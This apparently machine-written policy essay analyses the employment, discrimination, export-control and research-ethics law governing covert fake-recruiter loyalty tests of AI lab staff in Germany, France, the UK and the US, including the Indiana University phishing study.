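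If the lab suspects staff of wrongdoing, the ICO prefers it to start with records it already holds. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* gives the example of a recruitment agency that suspects staff of passing commercial secrets to a competitor. The agency uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects before it targets any further monitoring.

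### Germany: works councils and the money in the till

In Germany, a works council elected by employees may be able to stop a test before it begins. The employer needs the council's agreement (co-determination) on the matters listed in section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The list includes order in the workplace and employees' conduct there (number 1), and the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor conduct or performance (number 6). The courts apply number 6 to any device capable of such monitoring. These rights do not apply where employees haven't elected a works council.

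A decision of Germany's Federal Labour Court on 18 November 1999 (2 AZR 743/98) may be the closest any of these countries' courts have come to ruling on a recruitment test. According to a summary in SBZ, a German trade magazine, a company secretly put extra change in a saleswoman's till to see whether she would hand over the surplus. She did not record the money, and the company dismissed her. The court held that an employer may secretly test its employees' honesty, and that it doesn't need the works council's consent if it uses no technical aids. The saleswoman still won, because the company could not prove beyond doubt that it had put the extra money in the till.

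The ruling establishes that a staged temptation is not unlawful in itself, which the Strasbourg cases do not. But the saleswoman found the money at her employer's till during her ordinary work, and nobody urged her to keep it. A fake recruiter invents an identity, contacts the researcher through a private account and tries to persuade her. The till test also checked a plain duty of the saleswoman's job, whereas it is often less clear whether a researcher may accept a paid conversation with a stranger.

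The exemption for tests without technical aids would rarely help a lab either. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that a company's Facebook page fell under number 6, because customers could post comments on it about individual employees' performance. A test that runs through an online platform and stores every reply would probably fall under number 6 too. The court has been more lenient with anonymous tests. In April 2000 it decided that a bank did not need its works council's agreement to have outsiders test the service at its counters, because the bank could not link the results to individual employees or groups.

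Works councils can also negotiate stricter rules. In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) quotes an agreement that bans checks on performance and conduct under number 6 unless a separate agreement allows them. A lab with such an agreement would have to negotiate an exception, which would mean telling the works council how the test works.

Data protection law has become stricter since the saleswoman's case. Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets an employer process employee data to detect crimes only if documented facts give reason to suspect the person concerned. It covers handwritten notes as well as computer files. In *2 AZR 395/15* (2016), decided under the section's predecessor, the Bundesarbeitsgericht set the threshold at a simple initial suspicion, which must go beyond vague indications and guesswork. In *2 AZR 597/16* (2017), the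 court held that an employer could lawfully use a detective to investigate a concrete suspicion of a serious breach of duty. Schnebbe expected the court to keep to these principles under section 26, provided they also satisfied the EU's Court of Justice.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a provision in the state of Hesse that closely resembled section 26's general rule on employee data, and its reasoning cast serious doubt on that rule. Employers now often rely directly on the GDPR instead. The ruling did not concern section 26's sentence about detecting crimes, so a lab would be unwise to assume that suspicion is no longer required.

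German law gives reasonable support to testing a researcher whom the lab already suspects on documented grounds, but little beyond the 1999 ruling supports random tests that identify individuals. German labour lawyers also have reason to distrust undercover methods. Bund-Verlag's *Gläserne Belegschaften*, a handbook on employee data protection, describes two detectives who joined a branch of the supermarket chain Edeka as trainees and secretly filmed the staff, which led to pressure on those filmed to resign. Däubler (2021) notes that the detectives were also said to have incited some employees to take goods.

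### France: evidence obtained by a trick

Two articles of the French Labour Code govern most aspects of covert tests of staff. Article L1121-1 allows an employer to restrict people's rights only where the nature of the work justifies it and the restriction is proportionate to its aim. Article L1222-4 bars the employer from collecting personal information about an employee by any means it has not disclosed to them beforehand. The employer must also consult the elected staff committee before it introduces methods of monitoring staff, although the committee cannot veto them as a German works council can.

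French judges have objected to deception itself, which they call a stratagem. In a 2008 case, an employer suspected a man of working in his wife's restaurant during his paid hours and sent colleagues there posing as ordinary customers. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such disputes, refused to accept their evidence. In 2012 it ruled against the postal service, La Poste, which had slipped booby-trapped letters into a postal worker's round. The letters released ink when opened. The court held that the trap was a stratagem and the evidence from it unlawful.

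A fake recruiter combines the features of both cases, a false identity and a planted temptation. Until December 2023, a French lab could have assumed that the result would be useless in court. That month, the court's full assembly held that civil judges may admit unfairly obtained evidence if it is indispensable to proving a party's case and the harm to the other side's rights is strictly proportionate. This could help an employer who has caught a real thief and has no other proof, but it would help much less with a test, because the employer created the event it wants to prove.

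### The United States: polygraphs, organising and privacy

American law has no general equivalent of the GDPR or co-determination, but it does restrict the use of lie detectors to question staff about their loyalty. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an employee or job applicant take a lie detector test. They also may not use the results of such a test or punish someone for refusing one.

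Government employers are exempt, and federal agencies may give polygraphs to the staff of some defence and intelligence contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The government might therefore test some employees of a lab with a Pentagon contract, but this exemption does not let the lab run polygraphs itself. Narrower exemptions cover certain security companies and firms that handle controlled drugs.

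The exemption most relevant to a lab lets an employer request a polygraph as part of an ongoing investigation into a specific loss or injury to its business, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property involved, and the employer must reasonably suspect the employee of involvement and explain the basis for that suspicion in writing. The employer must give at least 48 hours' written notice, and the employee may stop the examination at any time. The employer cannot dismiss anyone over the polygraph result or a refusal to take the test without additional supporting evidence.

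A hidden recorder in a boardroom could start an investigation of this kind, but a failed simulated approach probably could not, because the lab has lost nothing. California also bars private employers from demanding or requiring a polygraph, and under section 432.2 of its Labor Code they may ask for one only after advising the employee in writing of the right to refuse.

Britain has no comparable statute for private employers, but a lab there would face the same doubts about consent, and polygraph data can reveal information about a person's health. In 1998, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected polygraph results as evidence in criminal trials, so employers there have little reason to collect them.

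Covert tests can also conflict with the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on this activity or create the impression that it is doing so. Recruiters look for grievances, so a tester posing as one would probably ask a researcher whether colleagues are unhappy, who is organising a letter to management and what people earn. These questions would turn a security test into surveillance of protected activity. The Act covers most researchers but not supervisors.

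California's constitution gives people a right to privacy enforceable against private companies. In *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009), an employer hid a camera in an office that two women shared, hoping to catch whoever was viewing pornography on a computer there at night. The camera never filmed the women at work. The state's supreme court agreed that it intruded on their privacy, but rejected their claim because the employer was responding to a specific problem and had kept the surveillance narrow. The European Court of Human Rights reasons similarly, but in California an employee must show a serious invasion of privacy before the employer has to justify itself. One unwelcome LinkedIn message is unlikely to meet that threshold.

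Two California statutes are more practical obstacles to covert tests. Section 980 of the Labor Code bars employers from asking employees to disclose personal social media, except when investigating suspected misconduct. A tester who got a researcher to share her private posts might breach it on the lab's behalf. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which has applied fully to employees' data since 2023, requires large companies to tell staff what kinds of data they collect and why, and to give staff access to their data on request.

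### A worked example: the consultant on LinkedIn

Suppose a lab wants to know how its researchers in San Francisco, Munich and London would react to a common first step in recruiting insiders. A testing firm invents a small consultancy and creates a LinkedIn profile for a fictitious partner there. The "partner" writes to one researcher in each city, praises a paper the researcher has published and offers $1,500 for an hour's conversation about "trends in model training".

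Staff who reply to a test message have not yet done anything wrong. Researchers have legitimate reasons to talk to outsiders, and in California an employer generally cannot stop staff from looking for another job. The lab should therefore write down what would count as a failure before it sends the first message. Accepting a paid consulting call without reporting it could breach a clear policy on outside work, and describing an unpublished training method would breach the duty of confidentiality. Saying "tell me more" should not count as a failure. If the lab has no policy on paid consulting or on reporting approaches from outsiders, it should adopt one and train staff on it before the test, since otherwise the test only measures whether they guessed the rule.

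The three offices then need different preparation.

| | California | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Tell staff in the privacy notice that tests take place and what data they produce; remove questions about pay, working conditions and organising | Reach agreement with any works council on method, data and consequences; document any suspicion; write an impact assessment | Write impact and legitimate-interests assessments; seek staff views; get senior management's approval |
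| **During** | Keep to text, since a secretly recorded call may be a crime | Stay within the works agreement; do not press someone who hesitates | Keep it short; collect nothing about politics, health or private life |
| **After** | Disclose the data on request; do not punish protected activity | Hear the employee, then the works council, before any dismissal | Let the employee see and challenge the result; follow a fair disciplinary procedure |

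Some precautions apply everywhere. LinkedIn's terms forbid false identities, so the testing firm risks losing its account unless LinkedIn agrees to the exercise. The tester should never ask for real secrets, and should end the conversation if a researcher begins to disclose one, because the lab would otherwise have paid an outsider to extract its own confidential information. He should also stop at the first clear answer, since each further message makes it easier to argue that the result came from his persistence rather than the researcher's disloyalty. The lab should tell the researcher soon afterwards that the approach was a test, particularly if she reported it and is worried that a foreign service has targeted her.

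Whether the lab could dismiss somebody over the test depends more on the city than on the conduct.

A lab in San Francisco could probably dismiss a researcher over the result of a covert test. Most employees in California work at will, so an employer can dismiss them without proving good cause. To challenge the dismissal, the researcher would have to show an unlawful reason, such as discrimination or retaliation for protected activity, or rely on a promise the lab had made. If the lab had told staff that it ran the tests only for training, the dismissal would invite a claim that the lab had broken its promise.

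The Munich researcher is much safer, because German law protects most employees with more than six months' service against unfair dismissal, except in small workplaces. The Bundesarbeitsgericht (2010), in notes for a moot court competition, treats a formal warning as the milder step that an employer normally has to consider first. For an unreported but harmless call, the lab could expect to justify a warning at most. Handing over real secrets could lead to dismissal. German courts have accepted the theft of goods worth less than 20 Deutschmarks as a possible ground for instant dismissal, and the Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 426/18* (2019) that even a strong suspicion of a breach can justify dismissal with notice.

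The lab would then have to get its evidence admitted. In *2 AZR 51/02* (2003), the Bundesarbeitsgericht treated secret filming as an intrusion on the employee's personality rights, but allowed the recordings where the employer had a concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious misconduct. A lab running a random test has no such suspicion. Peters and Mengel note that courts may also exclude evidence from unlawful monitoring of email or internet use. The saleswoman's case shows that an employer will lose anyway if it cannot prove what its tester planted or wrote. If there is a works council, the lab must also consult it before every dismissal, as Krause (2012) sets out in *Mitbestimmung in personellen Angelegenheiten III*.

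London falls between the two. Employees can generally claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. An employment tribunal would ask whether the lab genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation, and responded as a reasonable employer might. British tribunals do not automatically exclude evidence an employer gathered covertly. In *City and County of Swansea v Gayle* (2013), an appeal tribunal found nothing unfair in an employer secretly filming a man at a sports centre when he should have been working.

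But Gayle's employer had caught him doing something on his own initiative. A tribunal might well think it unreasonable to dismiss a researcher with a good record for accepting a call that her employer had arranged, especially if other staff who made the same mistake were only given training. If she had sent confidential files to the "consultant", the case for dismissal would be much stronger, but the lab would still have to explain why it had tested her.

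A lab could avoid most of these disputes by promising beforehand not to discipline anyone for failing a test, and by asking the testing firm to report only totals. The promise would reduce the consequences for staff, which European judges weigh, and make the test easier for a works council to accept. But it would also have to cover a researcher who is offered $1,500 by a stranger and sends him something she would evidently have sent to a real spy. The lab could not take away her access, because it would have promised never to learn her name.

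## Discrimination law and staff with family in adversary states

A lab that runs covert tests must choose whom to test. A state can pressure anyone whose relatives live under its control, so a security manager might want to start with engineers who have parents or siblings in China, Russia or Iran. Most of those engineers come from the same countries themselves or have parents who did. Selecting them would therefore be much like singling out staff by national origin, which employers in the United States and Britain generally may not do.

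Birthplace is an imperfect guide to whether an employee has family in an adversary state. A lab that relied on it would overlook a Texan whose husband grew up in Moscow and whose in-laws are within the Russian government's reach. It would also suspect a researcher whose whole family left Tehran in 1979 and who may have no relatives there.

Selecting staff by their relatives also gains the tester little. These employees differ from their colleagues in that an adversary state could threaten their families, and a tester cannot lawfully stage that threat. A fake bribe would show how they respond to money, which the lab could learn by testing staff without family abroad. Selection would help if the test appealed to patriotism towards a country of birth, but a lab that ran this test only on its Chinese-born staff would be testing their loyalty because of where they came from.

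### Title VII and its security exception

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars US employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court took national origin to mean the country where a person was born or from which their ancestors came. This does not include citizenship, so a rule against non-citizens breaches Title VII only if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

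Testing only engineers of Chinese descent would be disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A sincere fear of espionage would not excuse it. The Supreme Court held in *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991) that a benign motive does not make an openly discriminatory rule lawful. The case concerned a battery maker that kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead. Title VII allows national origin as a genuine job qualification, but courts read this exception very narrowly.

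Under *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges a transfer must show some harm to the terms of the job, though the harm need not be significant. The lab might argue that a test harms nobody who passes it, and a researcher who passed without ever hearing of the test might struggle to show such harm, while one who lost access to model weights after failing would probably show it easily.

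A more careful lab might test everyone with close relatives in a hostile state, whatever their own origin. A court could still treat the rule as a proxy for ancestry. If the court did not, an employee could claim disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group. The employer would then have to show that the rule was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it did, the employee could win by showing that the employer had refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that served the same purpose. Testing everyone with the same access would be an obvious option. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but the statute remains in force and employees can still sue.

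Section 703(g) of Title VII lets an employer reject an applicant or dismiss an employee who does not meet a security requirement for the job or the premises, if the requirement comes from a national-security programme under a federal statute or executive order. This exception applies when a defence contractor's engineer fails to get a clearance that the post requires, but not merely because a lab's own security team considers people with family in China too risky. It also covers only hiring and dismissal, so it offers little protection to an employer that singles people out for tests.

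The Trump administration has moved some way towards involvement in labs' vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help secure the most advanced AI. The help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Because companies may decline this help, it is hard to describe as a requirement, and a lab that dismissed a researcher on an agency's advice would probably have to defend its decision under the ordinary rules.

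### Ancestry, citizenship and California law

The researcher could also sue under section 1981 of Title 42 of the US Code, which descends from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts. The section covers race, which the Supreme Court held in *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987) includes ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not birthplace alone. The claimant must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that the outcome would have been different without it. Section 1981 sets no cap on damages, while Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages together to $300,000 per claimant, even against the largest employers. Section 1981 also has no express security exception. The federal appeals court that covers California also applies it to discrimination against non-citizens, which matters to researchers on work visas.

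A provision of the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA), 8 U.S.C. 1324b, bars employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment or dismissal, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and permanent residents who have not delayed applying for citizenship, but not an engineer on a temporary H-1B work visa. It also bans national-origin discrimination by employers too small for Title VII to cover. Choosing someone for a test would not in itself breach the provision, but dismissing someone because of their citizenship could.

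California's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to employers with five or more staff and prohibits discrimination based on ancestry as well as national origin. It also covers discrimination based on whom an employee associates with, so a Texan employee with a Russian husband could probably bring a claim. The Act's security exception depends on federal or state security regulations, so a lab's private policy is not enough to invoke it.

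California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also applies when a lab hires an outside firm to look into someone's background. The lab must generally disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written authorisation and let the person request the report. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article in the US law and policy journal Just Security, relays Senate testimony from Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive material and give labs only a recommendation about access. That would protect sources, but employees would have to answer allegations they could not read.

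### Export controls restrict technology

Technology companies often ask about nationality because of export controls. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A company may therefore need a licence before it can show a file to a Chinese engineer on a work visa. Just Security notes that each application covers one person and that the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work while it waits. The government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals to see technical data on weapons.

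This duty applies to particular technology and gives a company no general permission to turn people away. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet first issued in April 2023, warns that employers have broken the INA because they misunderstood export law. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum generally count as "U.S. persons" under the export rules, as citizens do, so a company needs no licence to show them controlled technology. According to the Justice Department, Honda Aircraft restricted some job advertisements to citizens, and others to citizens and permanent residents, because it misread the rules.

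General Motors made a different mistake by requiring permanent residents to produce foreign passports and combining its export checks with its checks on the right to work. The Justice Department announced a settlement with the company alongside the 2023 fact sheet. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties, train its staff, revise its policies and accept monitoring, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A lab can avoid this mistake by checking export status separately from the right to work, and only for people whose work involves controlled technology.

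The Justice Department's largest test of the principle ended without a ruling. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had discriminated against them at several stages of hiring. SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional, and the case stalled for more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). The department then dropped the case. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an administrative judge dismissed the complaint with prejudice on 24 February 2025, which prevents the department from bringing it again, and a federal court soon dismissed SpaceX's own suit as moot. The law hasn't changed, and individuals can bring complaints themselves even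 if the government has lost interest in such cases.

Export status is a poor guide to whether a hostile state can reach someone's family, as five hypothetical engineers show.

| Engineer | Can a hostile state reach relatives? | Might the lab need an export licence? | Protection from citizenship discrimination under the INA |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in Chengdu, parents still there | Yes | No | Yes |
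| Permanent resident from Russia, sister in Moscow | Yes | No | Yes, unless he delayed applying for citizenship |
| Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, parents in Canada | Perhaps not | Yes, for controlled technology | No |
| Refugee from Iran, brother in Tehran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Texan with in-laws in Moscow | Yes | No | Yes |

The Saudi engineer arrested over the recorder at OpenAI had a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Export rules normally treat green card holders as U.S. persons, so ordinary export screening would not have limited his access.

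### The British rules

The UK's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on race, which it defines to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. A London lab that tested only staff who are Chinese citizens would therefore be discriminating directly. The same choice would be harder to judge in San Francisco because of the difference between citizenship and national origin.

In Britain, employers generally cannot justify direct race discrimination, even with accurate statistics. British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers longer and more sceptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum on arrival. In the *Roma Rights* case (2004), the House of Lords held that this was unlawful discrimination. A lab that tested Chinese-born staff more often because Chinese intelligence targets them more often would be using the same reasoning.

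A rule about where relatives live would more likely count as indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Section 192 of the Act also permits proportionate action to safeguard national security and, unlike the American exception, does not depend on a government security programme. But the lab would have to persuade a tribunal that it was protecting national security as well as its own trade secrets, and that testing everyone with similar access would not have been enough.

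### How government vetting handles foreign relatives

Governments openly weigh family ties when deciding who may see classified information. In the United States, officials use the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4). Under Guideline B, which covers foreign influence, they consider whether contact with a relative abroad creates a heightened risk of pressure or coercion, and which country the relative lives in.

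Having a relative in China does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials also consider what the relative does, how close the relationship is, and whether the applicant's ties to the United States are deep enough that he or she would resolve a conflict of interest in its favour. Reporting foreign contacts promptly helps the applicant. But officials must resolve any remaining doubt on the side of national security, so an applicant who has done nothing wrong can be turned down because of where a relative lives.

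The clearance process gives that applicant some protection. Under Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, the government may not discriminate by national origin in granting access to classified information. It must give anyone it turns down written reasons, as full as security allows. The applicant may then request the documents behind those reasons, use a lawyer at their own expense, reply, and appeal to a panel. Defence contractors' employees can usually also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have generally refused to review the substance of clearance decisions.

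A lab employee in California without a clearance may have none of these protections. Her employer can usually move her off a project without giving reasons, and the person who judges her may report to the executive who wants the problem gone. A lab could copy the notice, the right of reply and the independent appeal, but not the government's access to intelligence about whether a particular foreign service is pursuing her. It also could not send most of its foreign staff through the official process, because clearances are normally for US citizens.

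Just Security recommends that labs adapt SEAD-4 for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, and apply lighter checks to everyone else. Its case for matching scrutiny to access is good. But if a lab asked Guideline B's questions without also adopting the right of reply, employees could not contest the suspicions their answers raised. Section 703(g) would also not protect the lab unless a government programme required the vetting.

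### The dispute over foreign staff at AI labs

A broad exclusion would remove much of the workforce that builds frontier models. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. In another study it cites, 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China. These figures don't measure how many of those researchers a state could pressure, and many people who studied abroad are now US citizens.

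In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening of staff and applicants over concerns about Chinese espionage, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Constantin reports that in 2025 OpenAI appointed an FBI veteran, Aristedes Mahairas, to run corporate security, and that Anthropic formed a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting and insider-risk monitoring, but that description doesn't make clear whether having foreign relatives counts against anyone.

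In 2026 the debate shifted to whether foreign employees should have access at all. In April, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, argued for a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI workers, whom she called a "national strategic asset", according to Dwoskin and colleagues. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, but that industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order.

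On 12 June, a week after NSPM-11 offered help with vetting, the US government issued an export-control order that barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

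The order is weak evidence that officials distrusted Anthropic's foreign staff. The company believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Export law restricts foreign persons' access, so an order about a model also shut out foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls can apply to any company whose foreign staff use a restricted model, even indirectly through internal tools or automated agents. A future order could therefore force a lab to sort its staff by nationality at short notice, regardless of whether it trusts them.

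Critics of exclusion argue that it would harm American security as well as the people excluded. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that nationality-based bans shrink US research capacity and push talent elsewhere. Simon would keep education and basic research open and put targeted safeguards around defined sensitive fields. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a researcher who is denied a federal grant on security grounds still has the idea, may conclude that it is valuable, and in rare cases may offer it to a hostile state. The same could plausibly happen at an AI lab, since a dismissed engineer leaves with years of know-how. But this argument about incentives does not show how often exclusion leads people to pass on what they know.

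October's arrest at OpenAI revived calls for heavier vetting. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that some technology leaders regard the industry's dependence on foreign talent as a security risk. Before the arrest, Just Security had taken a middle position, opposing a bar on foreigners as a class but supporting close scrutiny of the contacts and conduct of those with sensitive access.

One of its models is a rule in the arms-export regulations, ITAR section 126.18, under which certain companies screen staff for "substantive contacts" with listed countries. These include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with the country's nationals. The rule was written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so a US lab can use it only as a template. Read literally, it would also cover an employee's weekly calls to their mother in Shanghai. Screening by contacts instead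 of birthplace makes the inquiry more individual, but much of the burden still falls on people born in the listed countries.

### Testing by access, disclosure and help for families

The simplest way to avoid selecting by ancestry is to give the same test to everyone with the same access. Suppose 200 people can reach a lab's model weights and 40 of them have close relatives in hostile states. By testing all 200, the lab would learn everything it could have learned from testing only the 40, and it would not need a list of where employees' relatives live. If the budget covers only 50 tests, the lab can draw 50 names at random from the 200.

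The lab has to be neutral both in choosing whom to test and in how it approaches them. It should select staff by what they can access in its systems, before anyone looks at the names. It should then use the same pretext for everyone or assign several pretexts at random. A testing firm that researches its targets will be tempted to write to a Chinese-born engineer in Mandarin about serving the motherland and to offer everyone else consulting work. That would be unequal treatment even if the selection were fair. These rules make the test less like real recruitment, which states tailor to the person, but they remove the clearest ground for a discrimination claim.

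Testing all staff equally still cannot show who would yield to a threat against relatives, so the lab has to rely on what employees disclose. It could invite staff to declare relatives in hostile states, but few would volunteer this if they thought they could lose a project over it. The declarations would also form a list of employees whom a foreign intelligence service could coerce, and that service would have a strong reason to steal it.

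A better rule would ask every employee, whatever their national origin, to report certain events: an official visits a relative, a stranger asks about the employee's work through the family, or someone makes a passport or a job in the home country depend on a favour. Most staff would never have anything to report. The lab should promise that a report will not by itself lead to dismissal or a lasting loss of access. If it needs to restrict access temporarily, it can keep the employee on full pay and set a date for review.

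Employees also need reason to think reporting will help. A lab could offer them a confidential contact outside the management chain, pay for an independent lawyer, and help them approach the FBI or, in Britain, the police if they wish. It could pay for relatives to move if they are willing and able to leave. Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights would also help, because employees could then truthfully tell a recruiter that they cannot deliver the weights alone.

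Immigration law limits how far money can help staff move their parents to the United States. A US citizen aged 21 or over can sponsor a parent for permanent residence, but a green-card holder cannot. The faster path to citizenship that Mulligan proposed would therefore improve security by letting some engineers move their parents out of an adversary state's reach sooner. It would not help parents whose government has taken their passports or who do not want to leave home.

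## Research ethics rules on deceiving people who have not agreed

Some behaviour changes when people know they are being studied. If an experimenter warned students that a fake email was coming, he would learn only how they treat an email they expect to be fake. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore written rules on when they may deceive people who have not agreed to it. Few of these rules bind an AI lab, but a lab can use them to judge its own plans.

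### The conditions for deception

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, covers deception in standard 8.07 of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data.

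To meet the requirement of value, a psychologist must weigh benefits against drawbacks, but the ban on deception about severe distress applies however important the research is.

LibreTexts' *APA Code of Ethics* reproduces a separate standard, 8.05, which allows some workplace studies of job or organisational effectiveness without consent. The study must be unlikely to cause distress or harm, keep results confidential and pose no risk to anyone's employability. A lab that means to discipline staff who fail a test could not meet the employability condition.

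The US government's policy for research on people, known as the Common Rule, is more procedural. Under the text in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), an institutional review board, or ethics committee, can waive consent or alter what participants hear beforehand. It must first find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
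- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead
- the waiver will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare
- participants will receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The rule doesn't specify whose daily life. If it means the subjects' own, a frontier lab could argue that foreign recruiters already pursue its staff, so a fake one adds little risk. That reading would let researchers do more to people because they were already in danger, which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to protect them.

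Section 46.104(d)(3) of the Common Rule also exempts some harmless experiments from most of the rule's requirements. An experiment that involves deception qualifies only if participants agreed beforehand that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of its purpose. *Attachment B* (2017), by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explains that the exemption covers work where the risk is low and prior agreement respects participants' autonomy.

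Computer research has its own ethics guidance in *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. The report addresses corporate researchers as well as academics. It accepts that researchers may sometimes deceive people who have not consented, but an ethics board may require a debriefing, in which researchers explain the deception afterwards to repair trust. It also warns against arbitrarily choosing people by national origin, so a lab that singled out its Chinese-born engineers for testing would have an ethical problem as well as a legal one.

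*The Menlo Report* also points out that a waiver from an ethics board may leave researchers liable under laws that require consent. The APA, for instance, lets psychologists who use deception wait until the debriefing to ask for permission to use a recording, which is too late under California's recording law.

### Phishing students at Indiana University

In spring 2005, researchers at Indiana University tested whether students would give up their passwords more readily if a phishing email seemed to come from a friend (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007, *Social Phishing*). They used social networking sites to identify students' friends, then forged emails between them. The emails linked to a site outside the university that asked for a university password. The researchers checked each password through the university's own login service and did not store it. They found that students were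 far more likely to give up their passwords when the email appeared to come from a friend.

The university's ethics committee allowed the experiment to go ahead without the students' prior consent. *'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study* (Indiana Daily Student, 2005) reports that the committee's chair, the psychologist Peter Finn, said it had considered whether the risk exceeded that of daily life, whether the research needed to surprise the students, how the lack of consent would affect them, and whether they would be properly debriefed.

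The experiment involved 1,731 students, of whom 921 received the emails and 810 had their addresses forged as senders. The campus support centre received 30 complaints, and seven students asked the researchers to exclude them. On a blog set up for anonymous comments, most of the 440 posts in three days were supportive, but some students called the study unethical, illegal or fraudulent and wanted the researchers expelled or prosecuted. Nobody who posted admitted to falling for the email, though many said they were writing on behalf of friends who had.

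The complaints suggest that the committee was right to expect limited harm, though people who felt foolish may have kept quiet. Some of the harm also fell on students who were not being tested. Those whose names the researchers had forged heard from puzzled friends and thought their computers had a virus. Some may have changed their passwords unnecessarily near the end of the semester. The researchers had coordinated with the university's security office, but the student newspaper reported that they had not warned the university's IT service, and some students got little help at its desks.

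A fake recruiter could do similar harm by falsely claiming that a real colleague had recommended the target. The colleague might then come under suspicion of helping a foreign service.

### Whether to tell people afterwards

Two years after the Indiana experiment, Markus Jakobsson, one of its authors, and Finn questioned whether researchers should debrief people at all after realistic phishing studies. CAIDA's *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009), a post from an internet research centre in California, quotes their argument. They reasoned that the fake attack itself does not harm a participant whose data is safe, but that learning of the deception may upset them. They added that "the right to know the truth is not a recognized absolute right".

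CAIDA replied that if people would object to the deception, that is hardly a reason to hide it from them. *The Menlo Report* later took a middle position. It allows researchers to ask to skip the debriefing on the grounds that it would hurt people more than the attack did, but an ethics board must weigh that claim. In 2018 Finn himself supported debriefing. He and the ethicist David Resnik argued that phishing experiments can be ethical without ordinary consent if researchers minimise the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out beforehand and debrief them at the end.

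Failing to tell people afterward that they were deceived is even harder to justify when the test used a fake recruiter. Someone who deletes a phishing email has probably soon forgotten it, but an engineer who has spent a week wondering whether a foreign intelligence service knows where her parents live will keep wondering until someone tells her it was a test.

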